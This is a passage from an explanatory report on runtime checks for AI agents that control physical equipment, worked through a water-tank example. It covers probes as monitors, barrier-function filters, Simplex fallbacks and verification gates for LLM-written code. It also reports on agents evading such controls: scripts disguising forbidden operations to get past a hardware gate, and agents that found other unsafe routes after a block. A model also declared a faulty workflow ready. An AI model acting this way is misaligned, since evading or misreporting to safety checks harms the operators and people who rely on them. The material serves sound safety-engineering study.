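The network receives only 0.8 and 0.15. If it has learned the task, it outputs 0.95, and ordinary code multiplies this by the capacity to get 950 litres. The two ratios and the network's output are the same if the quantities are given in cubic metres and seconds. A tank ten times as large, with ten times the water and flow, also gives the same ratios, so the network can handle it even if the training data included no tank of that size.

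The guarantee covers only scaling, so a badly trained network could output 0.5 and still pass any test of its units. The method also needs correct labels and a complete list of relevant quantities. If someone enters a flow of 15 US gallons a minute as litres, the second ratio is 0.15 when it should be 0.57. The method would also fail if the tank had a leak that nobody included. The mathematician Soledad Villar and her colleagues developed a general version of this approach and illustrated it with simple simulated systems from physics and ecology. The approach is harder to apply to camera images, because pixels don't come with a list of physical quantities.

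Robot policies already use dimensionless numbers, since dividing millimetres by a range in millimetres cancels the unit. But that range is based on percentiles, which depend on which recordings someone collected, whereas the capacity used to scale a tank's volume is a property of the tank.

Duan and colleagues remove part of that dependence by splitting each movement into a direction and a distance. A movement of 3 mm forward and 4 mm up has a length of 5 mm, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8) in any unit and any dataset. Only the distance still needs a scale. For a policy with 0.23 billion parameters trained on a mixture of datasets, the new format raised success in a simulated benchmark by 10.3 percentage points over ordinary bins. They also reported gains on real robots. The format prevents mismatched statistics from changing the direction of a movement, but the movement can still be too long.

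Haynes also proposes applying dimensional types to the training program and to each published set of weights. Training adjusts a weight using the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, which has the dimension of the error divided by that of the weight. If the error is in litres squared and the weight is a flow in litres per minute, the derivative is in litre-minutes. The step size must then be in units of 1/minute² for the update to be a flow. Ordinary training uses one number without units as the step size for many weights, so a strict checker would require more declarations.

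These checks would show that the derivative calculations are dimensionally consistent. Haynes treats whether training converges and how large the error is as separate questions. His paper supports the design with a theoretical result and worked constructions, so the design's value for training real models is still open. The design also assumes that someone has declared the quantities, which has not been done for an ordinary network's activations.

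### Check the outputs, or look inside as well?

One answer is to ignore the activations and check only the decoded command. The decoded value has a unit, a frame and a limit, so a check can reject 900 litres a minute however the network arrived at it. The check still works after the model is retrained, and it works with commercial models whose activations a plant's operator can't see. But it can miss a mistaken command that is physically plausible, like the 3 litres a minute that began as a pressure of 3 bar.

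Internal evidence might catch some of those mistakes. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a monitor could have compared the object recovered by the probe with the one the arm was approaching, and raised an alarm when they differed. A check on the arm's speed or position would not have detected the mistake. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) proposes linear probes as a lightweight monitor for π0.5 while the robot is running. For an agent controlling the pump, a probe might detect that a number came from a pressure reading, although nobody appears to have shown this for units in tool calls.

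False alarms limit how much such a monitor can do alone. Suppose one command in 1,000 is faulty, and a probe flags 90% of faulty commands and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 commands, it would raise about 50 false alarms and one true alarm. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second sensor reading, but not if it shuts down the plant.

A probe can reasonably slow a robot or send a command for review, since a false alarm would then cause little more than a delay. But the probe shouldn't be able to approve a command that the output check has rejected, because its reading is a statistical estimate that may become inaccurate after the model's next round of training.

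## How does a runtime check reject a correctly typed but unsafe command?

Case 4 of the faulty commands, 30 litres a minute for ten minutes, would overfill the tank even though its units are correct and its values are within range. Li and colleagues point out that a tool call runs as soon as the agent makes it, so a check on such a command has to act quickly.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) places such a check between the main controller (here, the agent) and the plant. The check uses the plant's state and the requested command to compute a safe command as close as possible to the request. It makes no assumptions about how the controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the check again when the controller changes.

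### Range limits, rate limits and interlocks

The simplest operating limits are fixed numbers. A range limit keeps the tank's flow between 0 and 60 litres a minute, as a refinement type does in code. A rate limit restricts how quickly a command may change. It might let the flow rise by at most 10 litres a minute each second, so the pump doesn't jump to full power and cause a pressure surge in the pipes.

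An interlock prevents one action while a certain condition holds. For example, a lift's doors can't open while the lift is moving. The tank could have a float switch that cuts the pump's power whenever the water reaches 990 litres.

| Case | Range limit, after unit conversion | Float switch at 990 L |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pressure in the flow field | Passes 3 L/min | Not reached |
| 2. 15 read as litres a second | Rejects 900 L/min | Not needed |
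| 3. 15 read as US gallons a minute | Passes 56.8 L/min | Stops the pump after 3 min 21 s |
| 4. Too much water | Passes 30 L/min | Stops the pump after 6 min 20 s |
| 5. The same, with a faulty level sensor | Passes 30 L/min | Stops the pump after 6 min 20 s |
| 6. A sound command nobody wanted | Passes 15 L/min | Not reached |

The rate limit catches none of these cases. Each command specifies a steady flow, so the limit only makes the pump take a few seconds to reach it. The float switch works in case 5 because it doesn't use the level sensor.

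The switch has to be below the rim because a pump takes time to stop. If it slows steadily from 60 litres a minute to zero over 20 seconds, it adds another 10 litres. With 995 litres in the tank and the pump at full flow, nothing has spilled, but an overflow is inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that meet a limit now from the smaller set in which a controller can keep meeting it. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed, but it is outside the smaller set. The calculations below ignore the pump's slowdown, but a real system would lower its 1,000-litre limit by 10 litres to allow for it.

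### A control barrier function for the tank

The float switch does nothing until the tank is almost full. A control barrier function lets a safety filter reduce the flow gradually instead. It is a formula, h, that is positive while the plant is inside its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, h can be the free space in litres, where V is the present volume:

h = 1000 − V

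Requiring only that h stay positive would allow full flow until the last moment. The filter also limits how fast the free space may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses, with the unit "per minute". The free space may shrink quickly while there is a lot of it, but not at all once it reaches zero. If the pump adds water at a rate q, then dV/dt = q, and so dh/dt = −q. Substituting this into the condition gives a limit on the flow:

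q ≤ α × (1000 − V)

With α = 0.1 per minute and 800 litres in the tank, the limit is 0.1 × 200 = 20 litres a minute. The filter reduces a request for 30 litres a minute to 20 and passes a request for 15 unchanged.

A robot arm has several motors, so many commands may satisfy the condition on h. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on controller design, describes the usual way to choose among them. The filter sends the command that meets the condition with the smallest squared distance from the request. Finding that command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. With one pump, the filter sends the smaller of the request and the limit.

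*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that conditions of this kind keep a system inside its safe set. For the tank, the condition implies that

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the tank never overflows. In case 4, the filter first sets the flow to 20 litres a minute, then lowers it steadily as the tank fills. After ten minutes the pump is adding about 7 litres a minute and the tank holds 926 litres.

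The same filter also interferes with the sound command. It allows the full 15 litres a minute until the tank holds 850 litres, when the limit falls to 15, and then starts to reduce the flow. The tank ends at 923 litres instead of 950. Raising α to 0.3 solves this, because the limit at 950 litres is then 0.3 × 50 = 15. Case 4 would then end at 986 litres, still without an overflow but with less room to spare. A lower α therefore leaves a larger safety margin but makes the filter more likely to restrict a sound command.

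### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that dV/dt = q, which may not hold for a real tank. Suppose a second pipe adds 5 litres a minute. With α = 0.1, the condition becomes q + 5 ≤ 0.1 × (1000 − V). Once there are fewer than 50 litres of free space, q would have to be negative. This pump can't remove water, so no available command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits, and derives tests for linear systems that show in advance where a permitted command always exists.

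If the filter calculates a new limit only every few minutes and holds it in between, the tank still can't overflow as long as α multiplied by that interval is at most 1. For α = 0.1, the interval can be up to ten minutes. But this is guaranteed only if each reading is current. If the reading is a minute old and the pump is running at full flow, the tank may hold 60 litres more than the reading shows. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses a common remedy in a related design, adding a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step.

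The effect of an error in the model depends on the kind of error. If the pump always delivers 10% more than the command, the free space shrinks 10% faster but still never reaches zero. An unnoticed inflow of 5 litres a minute is more serious because it can overfill the tank. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, a filter can keep a system within an enlarged version of its safe set. If the pump could also remove water, the calculated volume would settle where 0.1 × (1000 − V) + 5 = 0, which is 1,050 litres. The engineer could set the filter's limit to 950 so that the volume settles at 1,000 instead. If the pump could only add water, no limit would stop the inflow from overfilling the tank, so the tank would need an overflow pipe.

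### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers can't verify with a simple one that they can. Crenshaw (2008) credits the computer scientist Lui Sha with describing it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". On the tank, the agent is the capable controller and the simple one just switches off the pump. If a decision module checks the plant once a minute, it works like this:

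1. The agent requests a flow.
2. The decision module predicts how much water the tank will hold a minute later.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still prevent an overflow from there. Switching off the pump adds no water, so the prediction only has to be 1,000 litres or less.
4. If the prediction passes, the module sends the agent's flow to the pump for one minute. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
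5. The agent gets control back when the plant meets a release condition.

In case 4, the water rises by 30 litres a minute until it reaches 980 litres. Another minute would take it to 1,010, so the module switches off the pump. Under the sound command, the water reaches 950 litres without interruption.

Step 3 is harder on a machine whose recoverable states don't fit a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that simulates the fallback manoeuvre during operation. It accepts a command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state engineers already know is safe. This avoids mapping every safe state in advance, but the prediction is less reliable for longer manoeuvres.

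If the agent regains control as soon as the danger passes, the pump may switch on and off repeatedly and wear out its motor. A latched design returns control only after a separate release condition is met, such as the level falling to 900 litres or an operator pressing a reset button.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to systems with deep-learning components and notes that each system needs its own switching rule. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such a rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region of states from which the fallback controller can recover. If they underestimate that region, the module takes control away too early.

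### ModelPlex: deriving the check from a proof

An engineer can make a mistake when turning a safety argument into code. ModelPlex, a method for deriving runtime checks from formal models, reduces that risk by having a theorem prover write the check. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain it with a water tank of their own:

1. An engineer writes a model of the controller and the tank. The controller may choose any flow f that satisfies −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) ÷ ε, where x is the present level, m is the maximum level and ε is the longest time between decisions. Negative flows drain the tank.
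2. A theorem prover shows that the level in this model always stays between 0 and m.
3. The prover turns the model into a formula that contains only arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it quickly.
4. During operation, a monitor puts the measured values into the formula. If the formula is false, a fallback action takes over.

The flow limit in step 1 has the same form as the barrier condition, with 1/ε in place of α. If our tank holds 980 litres and the controller decides once a minute, the limit is (1000 − 980) ÷ 1 = 20 litres a minute.

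ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The controller monitor applies the flow limit before a command reaches the pump. The model monitor compares the plant's behaviour with the model. For example, pumping at 15 litres a minute for one minute should raise the tank from 800 to 815 litres. If the sensor reads 845, there may be another inflow or a faulty sensor, and the proof no longer applies to the plant. The prediction monitor allows for errors up to a stated size. If the pump might deliver 5 litres a minute too much, the monitor requires 980 + (f + 5) × 1 ≤ 1000, which lowers the flow limit from 20 to 15 litres a minute.

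Mitsch and Platzer reject the simpler option of monitoring the safety requirement itself, x ≤ m, because that monitor would find a violation only after the tank had overflowed. They also acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real plant can differ from the model without limit.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares Simplex and ModelPlex. Both can reject a command and switch to a fallback, but ModelPlex also checks whether the plant still behaves like the model. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware.

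### Requirements that extend over time

Some requirements concern a period rather than one moment. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, gives engineers a precise way to write them. "For the next ten minutes, the tank must never hold more than 1,000 litres" becomes

always, from 0 to 10 minutes: V ≤ 1000

A monitor can return a yes-or-no answer or calculate a robustness value, which is the margin by which a requirement holds or fails. At any one moment, the value for V ≤ 1000 is 1000 − V. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. The sound command starts with a margin of 200 litres and ends with 50, so its robustness is 50. For case 4, the predicted margin falls from 200 to −100, so the robustness is −100. The server can return that number to show the agent that it asked for 100 litres too many.

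*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends logics with numerical values, partly because machine learning usually expresses its goals as costs or rewards. But combining these values can bring back the unit errors that a type system rejects. Suppose a requirement is that V ≤ 1000 litres and q ≤ 60 litres a minute. The sound command has margins of 50 litres and 45 litres a minute. The usual rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 45, even though the two margins have different dimensions. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.05 for the volume and 0.75 for the flow, so the volume is the tighter constraint.

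A monitor that uses only the measured level also couldn't measure the size of an overflow. The tank can't hold more than 1,000 litres, so the measured margin stops at zero however much water spills. The monitor needs predicted volumes or a lower threshold to prevent the spill.

For some requirements, a monitor can never prove a violation. If an operator says only that the tank must eventually reach 950 litres, no finite recording can prove that it never will. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that engineers can verify some properties they can't directly monitor. It also suggests that AI models could translate written requirements into candidate monitoring rules. Those rules would also need to be verified, since a model might write 10,000 litres instead of 1,000.

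### Blocking, correcting and falling back

The designs above leave different amounts of water in the tank after ten minutes:

| Check | Case 4: 30 L/min requested | Sound command: 15 L/min requested |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call if the predicted total is too high | 800 L | 950 L |
| Float switch at 990 L | 990 L | 950 L |
| Barrier function, α = 0.1 per minute | 926 L | 923 L |
| Barrier function, α = 0.3 per minute | 986 L | 950 L |
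| Simplex, with one decision a minute | 980 L | 950 L |

Blocking works well for this tool call because filling the tank can be delayed while the agent corrects its request. It also avoids partly carrying out a command that may be based on a misunderstanding. A robot arm that receives many commands a second can't stop for an explanation each time, so it is more practical for the filter to correct the command and report the change. If the filter reduced the tank command without reporting it, the agent would assume that 300 litres went in and plan its next step accordingly.

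A fallback must bring the machine to a state where it can safely stay. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can often stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in a safe area. A spacecraft may need to enter a safe orbit. Even for the tank, switching off the pump could be dangerous if the water cools a furnace. The filter would then need a minimum water level as well as a maximum, and the fallback controller would have to keep the water between them.

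### Why plants keep the safety system separate

A runtime check can fail along with the controller it supervises. Process plants therefore have safety systems with their own sensors, logic and valves. The main standards are IEC 61508, which covers functional safety in general, and IEC 61511, which applies it to the process industries. Under IEC 61511, designers must keep the safety system independent enough that a fault in the main control system doesn't disable it.

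Some invented figures show how much independence can matter. Suppose the tank's main controller overfills it once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If both systems instead share a level sensor that causes one in ten of the controller's failures, each of those failures also disables the safety system, and the tank overflows about once in 92 years.

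Simplex has the same weakness if all its parts run on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a plant safe only if the decision module and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system crash can stop both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs them on a separate chip. It also uses Simplex against malware in the main controller, which is a closer parallel to a manipulated agent.

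Separation also reduces complexity, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum point out in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A small safety system is easier to analyse than a large controller that also has to run the plant efficiently. For the tank, separation would mean that the agent has no tool for changing the float switch or its settings. Otherwise the agent could remove the limit after a command was blocked and try again.

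### Evidence from the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has supervised human pilots since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

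The system is a form of Simplex. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, which is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

Its designers put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system must not take over during aerial refuelling or landing, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. To avoid unnecessary recoveries, the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The results led to a rule that a recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot had warned that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system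 off.

Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. Even if those tests were independent and represented real flights, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%, so it can fail despite its perfect test record. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and the Air Force had credited it with saving four pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, put the total at 10 pilots and 9 aircraft by May 2020, in a post quoted by Defence Blog.

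These rescues are strong evidence that a runtime check can prevent accidents outside the laboratory. They don't give a success rate, because the figures omit crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries that pilots didn't need. The system also relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't act if that computer fails, as a former F-16 instructor notes in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

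### Filters for learned robot policies

Researchers now put similar filters around vision-language-action models. Seshia and colleagues had recommended writing requirements for the whole system, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. A filter can enforce these requirements on the robot's final commands.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two earlier filters of this kind. One prevents collisions by applying geometric limits to the model's movements. The other adds limits that depend on what the objects are, so a robot might be allowed to carry a cup over a table but not over a laptop. More recent designs include *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026), which aims to protect the robot's full body.

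A safe robot may still fail to do its job. Suppose a box stands between the robot's hand and a cup. The model keeps commanding the hand to move forward, and the filter keeps removing the part of the movement that would hit the box. The hand stays in front of the box and never reaches the cup. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by biasing the filter toward safe movements that lead around the obstacle, while keeping the barrier condition as a strict limit. The problem can also occur with policies that aren't learned. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters can leave a system stuck at an unwanted resting point or moving in an endless cycle.

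Corrections can also make the model's next decision worse, because they may move the robot into a position that rarely appeared in the training recordings, where the model is less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations to give the model more experience of the situations a filter creates. The filter doesn't need to change, but this approach loses some of the convenience of treating the model as a black box.

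Some hazards have no simple formula. A level sensor measures the tank's free space in litres, but a robot lifting an open bag has no comparable measure of how close the contents are to spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies filters that learn such a measure from camera images. In one example, a learned filter prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

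The paper attributes part of the difficulty to training with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". These give the filter little information about which movements are safer until the robot is almost at the limit. It is like replacing the tank's level sensor with a light that comes on when the tank is full. The paper proposes learning a smoother measure so that the filter can make small corrections earlier. However, the tank's proof starts from a known relationship between flow and volume, while a learned filter also depends on how accurately its training captured the hazard.

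## Can simulation or formal verification clear an agent's program before it runs?

A program can go wrong even if each of its commands would be safe alone. Suppose an agent's program calls run_pump(15, 10) and then run_pump(12, 5) to fill a 1,000-litre tank that already contains 800 litres. The first call alone would bring the tank to 950 litres and the second to 860, but together they add 210 litres, which is 10 too many. A safety filter would block the second call, but only after the first had run. Stopping partway does little harm with a tank of water, but in a laboratory it can ruin a sample, so it is better to find the fault before the program starts.

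Blocking unsafe actions one at a time may also leave the task undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of software agents that carry out transactions. A check blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### From proposal to release

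On the tank, a procedure for checking a whole program could work like this:

1. The agent writes a program.
2. A compiler checks that the program is well formed and uses the available functions correctly.
3. A rule checker looks for forbidden operations, such as changing the float switch's settings.
4. A digital twin of the tank runs the program and records each pump command and the resulting level.
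5. A gate compares this record with the operating limits.
6. If the program passes, the gate releases that exact version to the pump. Otherwise the agent receives the errors, revises the program and returns to step 2.

An agent may edit its program after a successful test, so the gate has to release the exact version that passed. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict gate for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that run much factory equipment. Any edit cancels all earlier results, since even a small change to a starting value can affect several checks. Before release, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hash of the version that last compiled. It also looks up each reported pass in a log, so the agent can't just claim that a test succeeded.

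A digital twin should copy a machine's access rules as well as its physics. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses and runs experiments. The simulated instrument, like the real one, accepts commands from only one token holder at a time and queues jobs in order. A twin without these rules might clear two programs that would compete for the same pump.

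### An authorization token for each call

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built for a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. The experiment holds charged particles in place and controls them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes its own control scripts and submits them as tool calls. A filter forwards each call to the hardware only if the call has an authorization token.

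A token works only for the exact call it was issued for. On the tank, an agent with a token for run_pump(15, 10) couldn't use it for run_pump(15, 20). Tokens from the automatic review also work only once.

In the automatic review, the filter first searches the script for known ways of reaching the host computer, such as running a system command. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate machine and compares each hardware operation with the limits the operator has set for each device, such as limits on laser frequencies, voltages and pulses.

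If a value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the call. If the script uses a device without configured limits, or the simulator can't reach a clear result, the filter blocks the call and refers it to the operator. The operator can then issue a token by hand. Instruments outside the simulator always need a token from the operator. The filter rejects any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no interface to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

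The filter also stores its approvals, so an identical script can get a new token without another simulation. This saves time but creates a risk when limits change. If an operator finds a weak pipe and lowers the pump's maximum from 60 to 40 litres a minute, a script approved under the old limit could still run the pump at 60 until the operator cancels the stored approval.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter with 1,932 scripts, many of them written to get around it. The filter rejected every openly written operation that exceeded a configured limit, including those whose values built up over repeated loops. It also approved all 631 scripts in a control set of realistic calibrations. On the Duke experiment, scripts that passed the filter cooled the ions and calibrated the lasers, with some advice from the operator.

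Some attacks succeeded. A script could disguise a forbidden operation by writing it in an unusual form, and the simulator didn't reproduce every feature of the device drivers. A separate tool that scans files could also run a new script before it had been reviewed. Wang and colleagues propose replacing the list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones. The filter would then be more likely to reject unfamiliar but harmless code than to accept a disguised attack.

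The simulation also follows only one path through each script. Its photon counter always returns zero, so if a script uses a measurement to choose its next operation, the simulation covers only one choice. A tank program with this problem might be:

```
if read_level() < 900:
    run_pump(15, 5)
else:
    run_pump(60, 10)
```

If the simulated level sensor always returns zero, the simulation never reaches the last line, which would add 600 litres to a nearly full tank. Simulating both branches would be easy here, but ten such decisions can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and a loop that waits for a particular measurement may have no fixed number of steps. The filter therefore rejects scripts that visibly branch on a measurement. The calibrations at Duke didn't need such branches, but many plant controllers do.

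### Laboratory protocols

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) used a digital twin to check workflows for robots at Argonne National Laboratory. Language models wrote a workflow for PCR, a method of copying DNA. The robots had to fill a plate with samples, seal it, heat it in a thermocycler, remove the seal and put the plate in a reader. The twin ran the laboratory's own control software with simulated robots. It detected collisions, missing plates and positions out of reach, and sent descriptions of the errors to the language models.

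Five of the six models, all from 2025, omitted the steps to open the thermocycler and the reader before inserting the plate. Each transfer was a valid command, so the error was in the sequence. GPT-5 produced a valid workflow on its first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both omissions after one error message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the omission reported in the message, so they needed three simulation runs.

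Asking a model to review its own work was less reliable. Without the simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed an error in its workflow that would have left two plates in one reader. It then declared the workflow ready, although the robots would still have pushed plates into closed machines.

The digital twin didn't simulate liquids or chemistry, so a workflow could pass and still fail as an experiment. The third version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's workflow passed every simulated check but never removed the plate's seal, which had to come off for the plate reader to give correct results. A researcher had to point this out.

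Written rules can catch some scientific errors. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 rules for programs that control a liquid-handling robot. One requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. A language model checks the program against the rules and reports violations before the robot starts.

The researchers tested this on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error. Two of the other 11, which came from the manufacturer's tutorials, turned out to reuse a tip as well. With the labels corrected, the three best models found all 15 faulty programs and raised one false alarm each. Their F1 score, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, was

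F1 = 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + false alarms + missed) = 30 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.968

Without the rules, the five models found every planted error but raised between three and eight false alarms each. A program that matched the rules against patterns in the code, without a language model, missed five errors and scored 0.741. So the models were better than pattern matching at following the code, and the rules kept them from flagging sound programs. But each planted error broke one of the written rules, so the test doesn't show how well the system finds errors that nobody anticipated.

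### Programs that compile but behave wrongly

A check that only reads a program can miss a lot, as tests on factory code show. Tu and colleagues gave seven language models 65 control tasks based on descriptions of ten industrial plants. They compared SemaPLC, a system for writing PLC code, with three earlier ones, and scored each program in two ways. The static score is the percentage of expected features, such as particular function calls and constants, that appear in the program's text. The dynamic score measures how closely the running program's outputs match those of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios.

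| System | Programs that compiled | Static score (0–100) | Dynamic score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 |

Among the three earlier systems, LLM4PLC has the highest static score and the lowest dynamic score. Part of the gap comes from programs that don't compile, which can earn static points for their text but get zero for behaviour. Compilation failures can't explain all of it, because when SemaPLC used GPT-5.5, all 65 programs compiled and the static score was still 84.1 against a dynamic score of 65.4. Some of the remaining mismatches may be harmless, since the dynamic score requires exact agreement with one reference program.

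In one task from a coking refinery, only running the code exposed an error. The controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both situations, so it returned the wrong setpoint when the test simulated a low flow. A range check would have accepted 2,500 because it is the correct setpoint when a transmitter fails. The agent fixed the program, and the system repeated its checks.

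In a separate test with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dynamic score was 23.1 when the agent generated code without any checks. Reviewing the code against the requirements and compiling it raised the score to 43.7, and also running it raised the score to 54.1. The full set of checks used almost four times as many tokens as generation alone. All these tests supplied artificial inputs to the controller code, so they don't show how a physical plant would respond.

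### Proving a property for every starting level

A simulation tests particular runs, while formal verification can cover every run that a model allows. Suppose an agent writes this program to fill the tank to 950 litres:

```
while read_level() < 950:
    run_pump(15, 10)
```

From 800 litres, the twin runs the pump once, reaches 950 litres and stops, so the program passes. An engineer could instead ask for a proof of this property:

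*For every starting volume from 0 to 1,000 litres, the tank never holds more than 1,000 litres.*

The engineer gives the conditions for an overflow to an SMT solver such as Z3, which SA4U uses to find unit errors. If V is the volume at the start of any pass through the loop, the conditions are:

- 0 ≤ V ≤ 1000
- V < 950, so the pump starts
- V + 150 > 1000, so the tank overflows

The solver finds a solution, such as V = 900, which leads to 1,050 litres. Any volume above 850 and below 950 would also cause an overflow. The agent can use this counterexample to repair the program:

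```
level = read_level()
if level < 950:
    run_pump(15, (950 - level) / 15)
```

The pump now adds exactly 950 − V litres, so the last condition becomes 950 > 1000, which is false for every starting volume. If the tank already holds 950 litres or more, the pump doesn't start. The property therefore holds for every permitted starting volume. As with the barrier function, the proof covers only the model of the tank, so the real tank still needs its runtime checks.

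Formal tools also can't decide every case. Tu and colleagues used a formal tool to check properties of 1,293 programs from SemaPLC. It reached a verdict on 75.7% of the properties for programs without timers or REAL numbers (which can have decimal places), but on none of the 174 properties for the 32 programs with timers. This gap is serious because even running a pump for ten minutes requires a timer.

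Even a "verified" program may not meet every requirement. In a separate set of 117 smaller tasks, SemaPLC's programs achieved what Tu and colleagues call a verified pass 72.6% of the time on average, but a program needed to satisfy only 80% of a task's properties to pass.

### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they check a program against a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and even a perfect check can approve a bad program if the specification is wrong. For example, a program that never starts the pump satisfies the property proved above, because the tank never overflows. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) therefore treats the soundness of a checker and the accuracy of its specification as separate problems, each needing its own evidence.

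Language models often write formal specifications that are valid but mean the wrong thing. In one benchmark covered in a review by Dantas and colleagues, models translated written descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. That range comes from a single benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, so better evidence could change these findings.

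Specifications from other sources contain errors too. PLC engineers examined the 117 smaller tasks, which came from an earlier benchmark, and found defects in the tests for 43 of them. Corrections to the benchmark addressed wrong constants, contradictory requirements and other problems. Robot tests have similar faults. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one system's failed attempts, which found that about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

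İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, tested an external check on a specification taken from written requirements. Before a machine enters service, engineers must decide which quantity each sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. For example, the reading from a sensor in the lid of a water tank falls as the water rises. If the controller has the sign reversed, it will keep adding water as the tank fills.

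A small language model proposed these settings. A separate gate released a plan only if fixed rules could derive both facts from the text, either alone or with a user's answer to one question. In 22 tasks, the requirement omitted a fact or contradicted itself, so there was no valid answer. The model invented a complete plan for 21 of them, and the gate rejected all 21.

The gate released 83 plans in the main test, none of them wrong. When İşcan replaced the model with an empty placeholder, the gate released the same 83 plans, so the model had contributed little. In a later test outside the benchmark, one of the 146 released plans was wrong.

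These results also depended on a simulated user who always answered correctly. The gate could derive both facts from the original text in only 13 of the 96 answerable tasks. When İşcan supplied wrong answers in the remaining tasks, the gate released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 trials (39%). If the requirement doesn't give a sensor's direction, the gate has nothing to compare the answer with. An engineer could add a few litres to the tank and see whether the reading rises or falls, but İşcan's study used only text.

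### From the simulator to the machine

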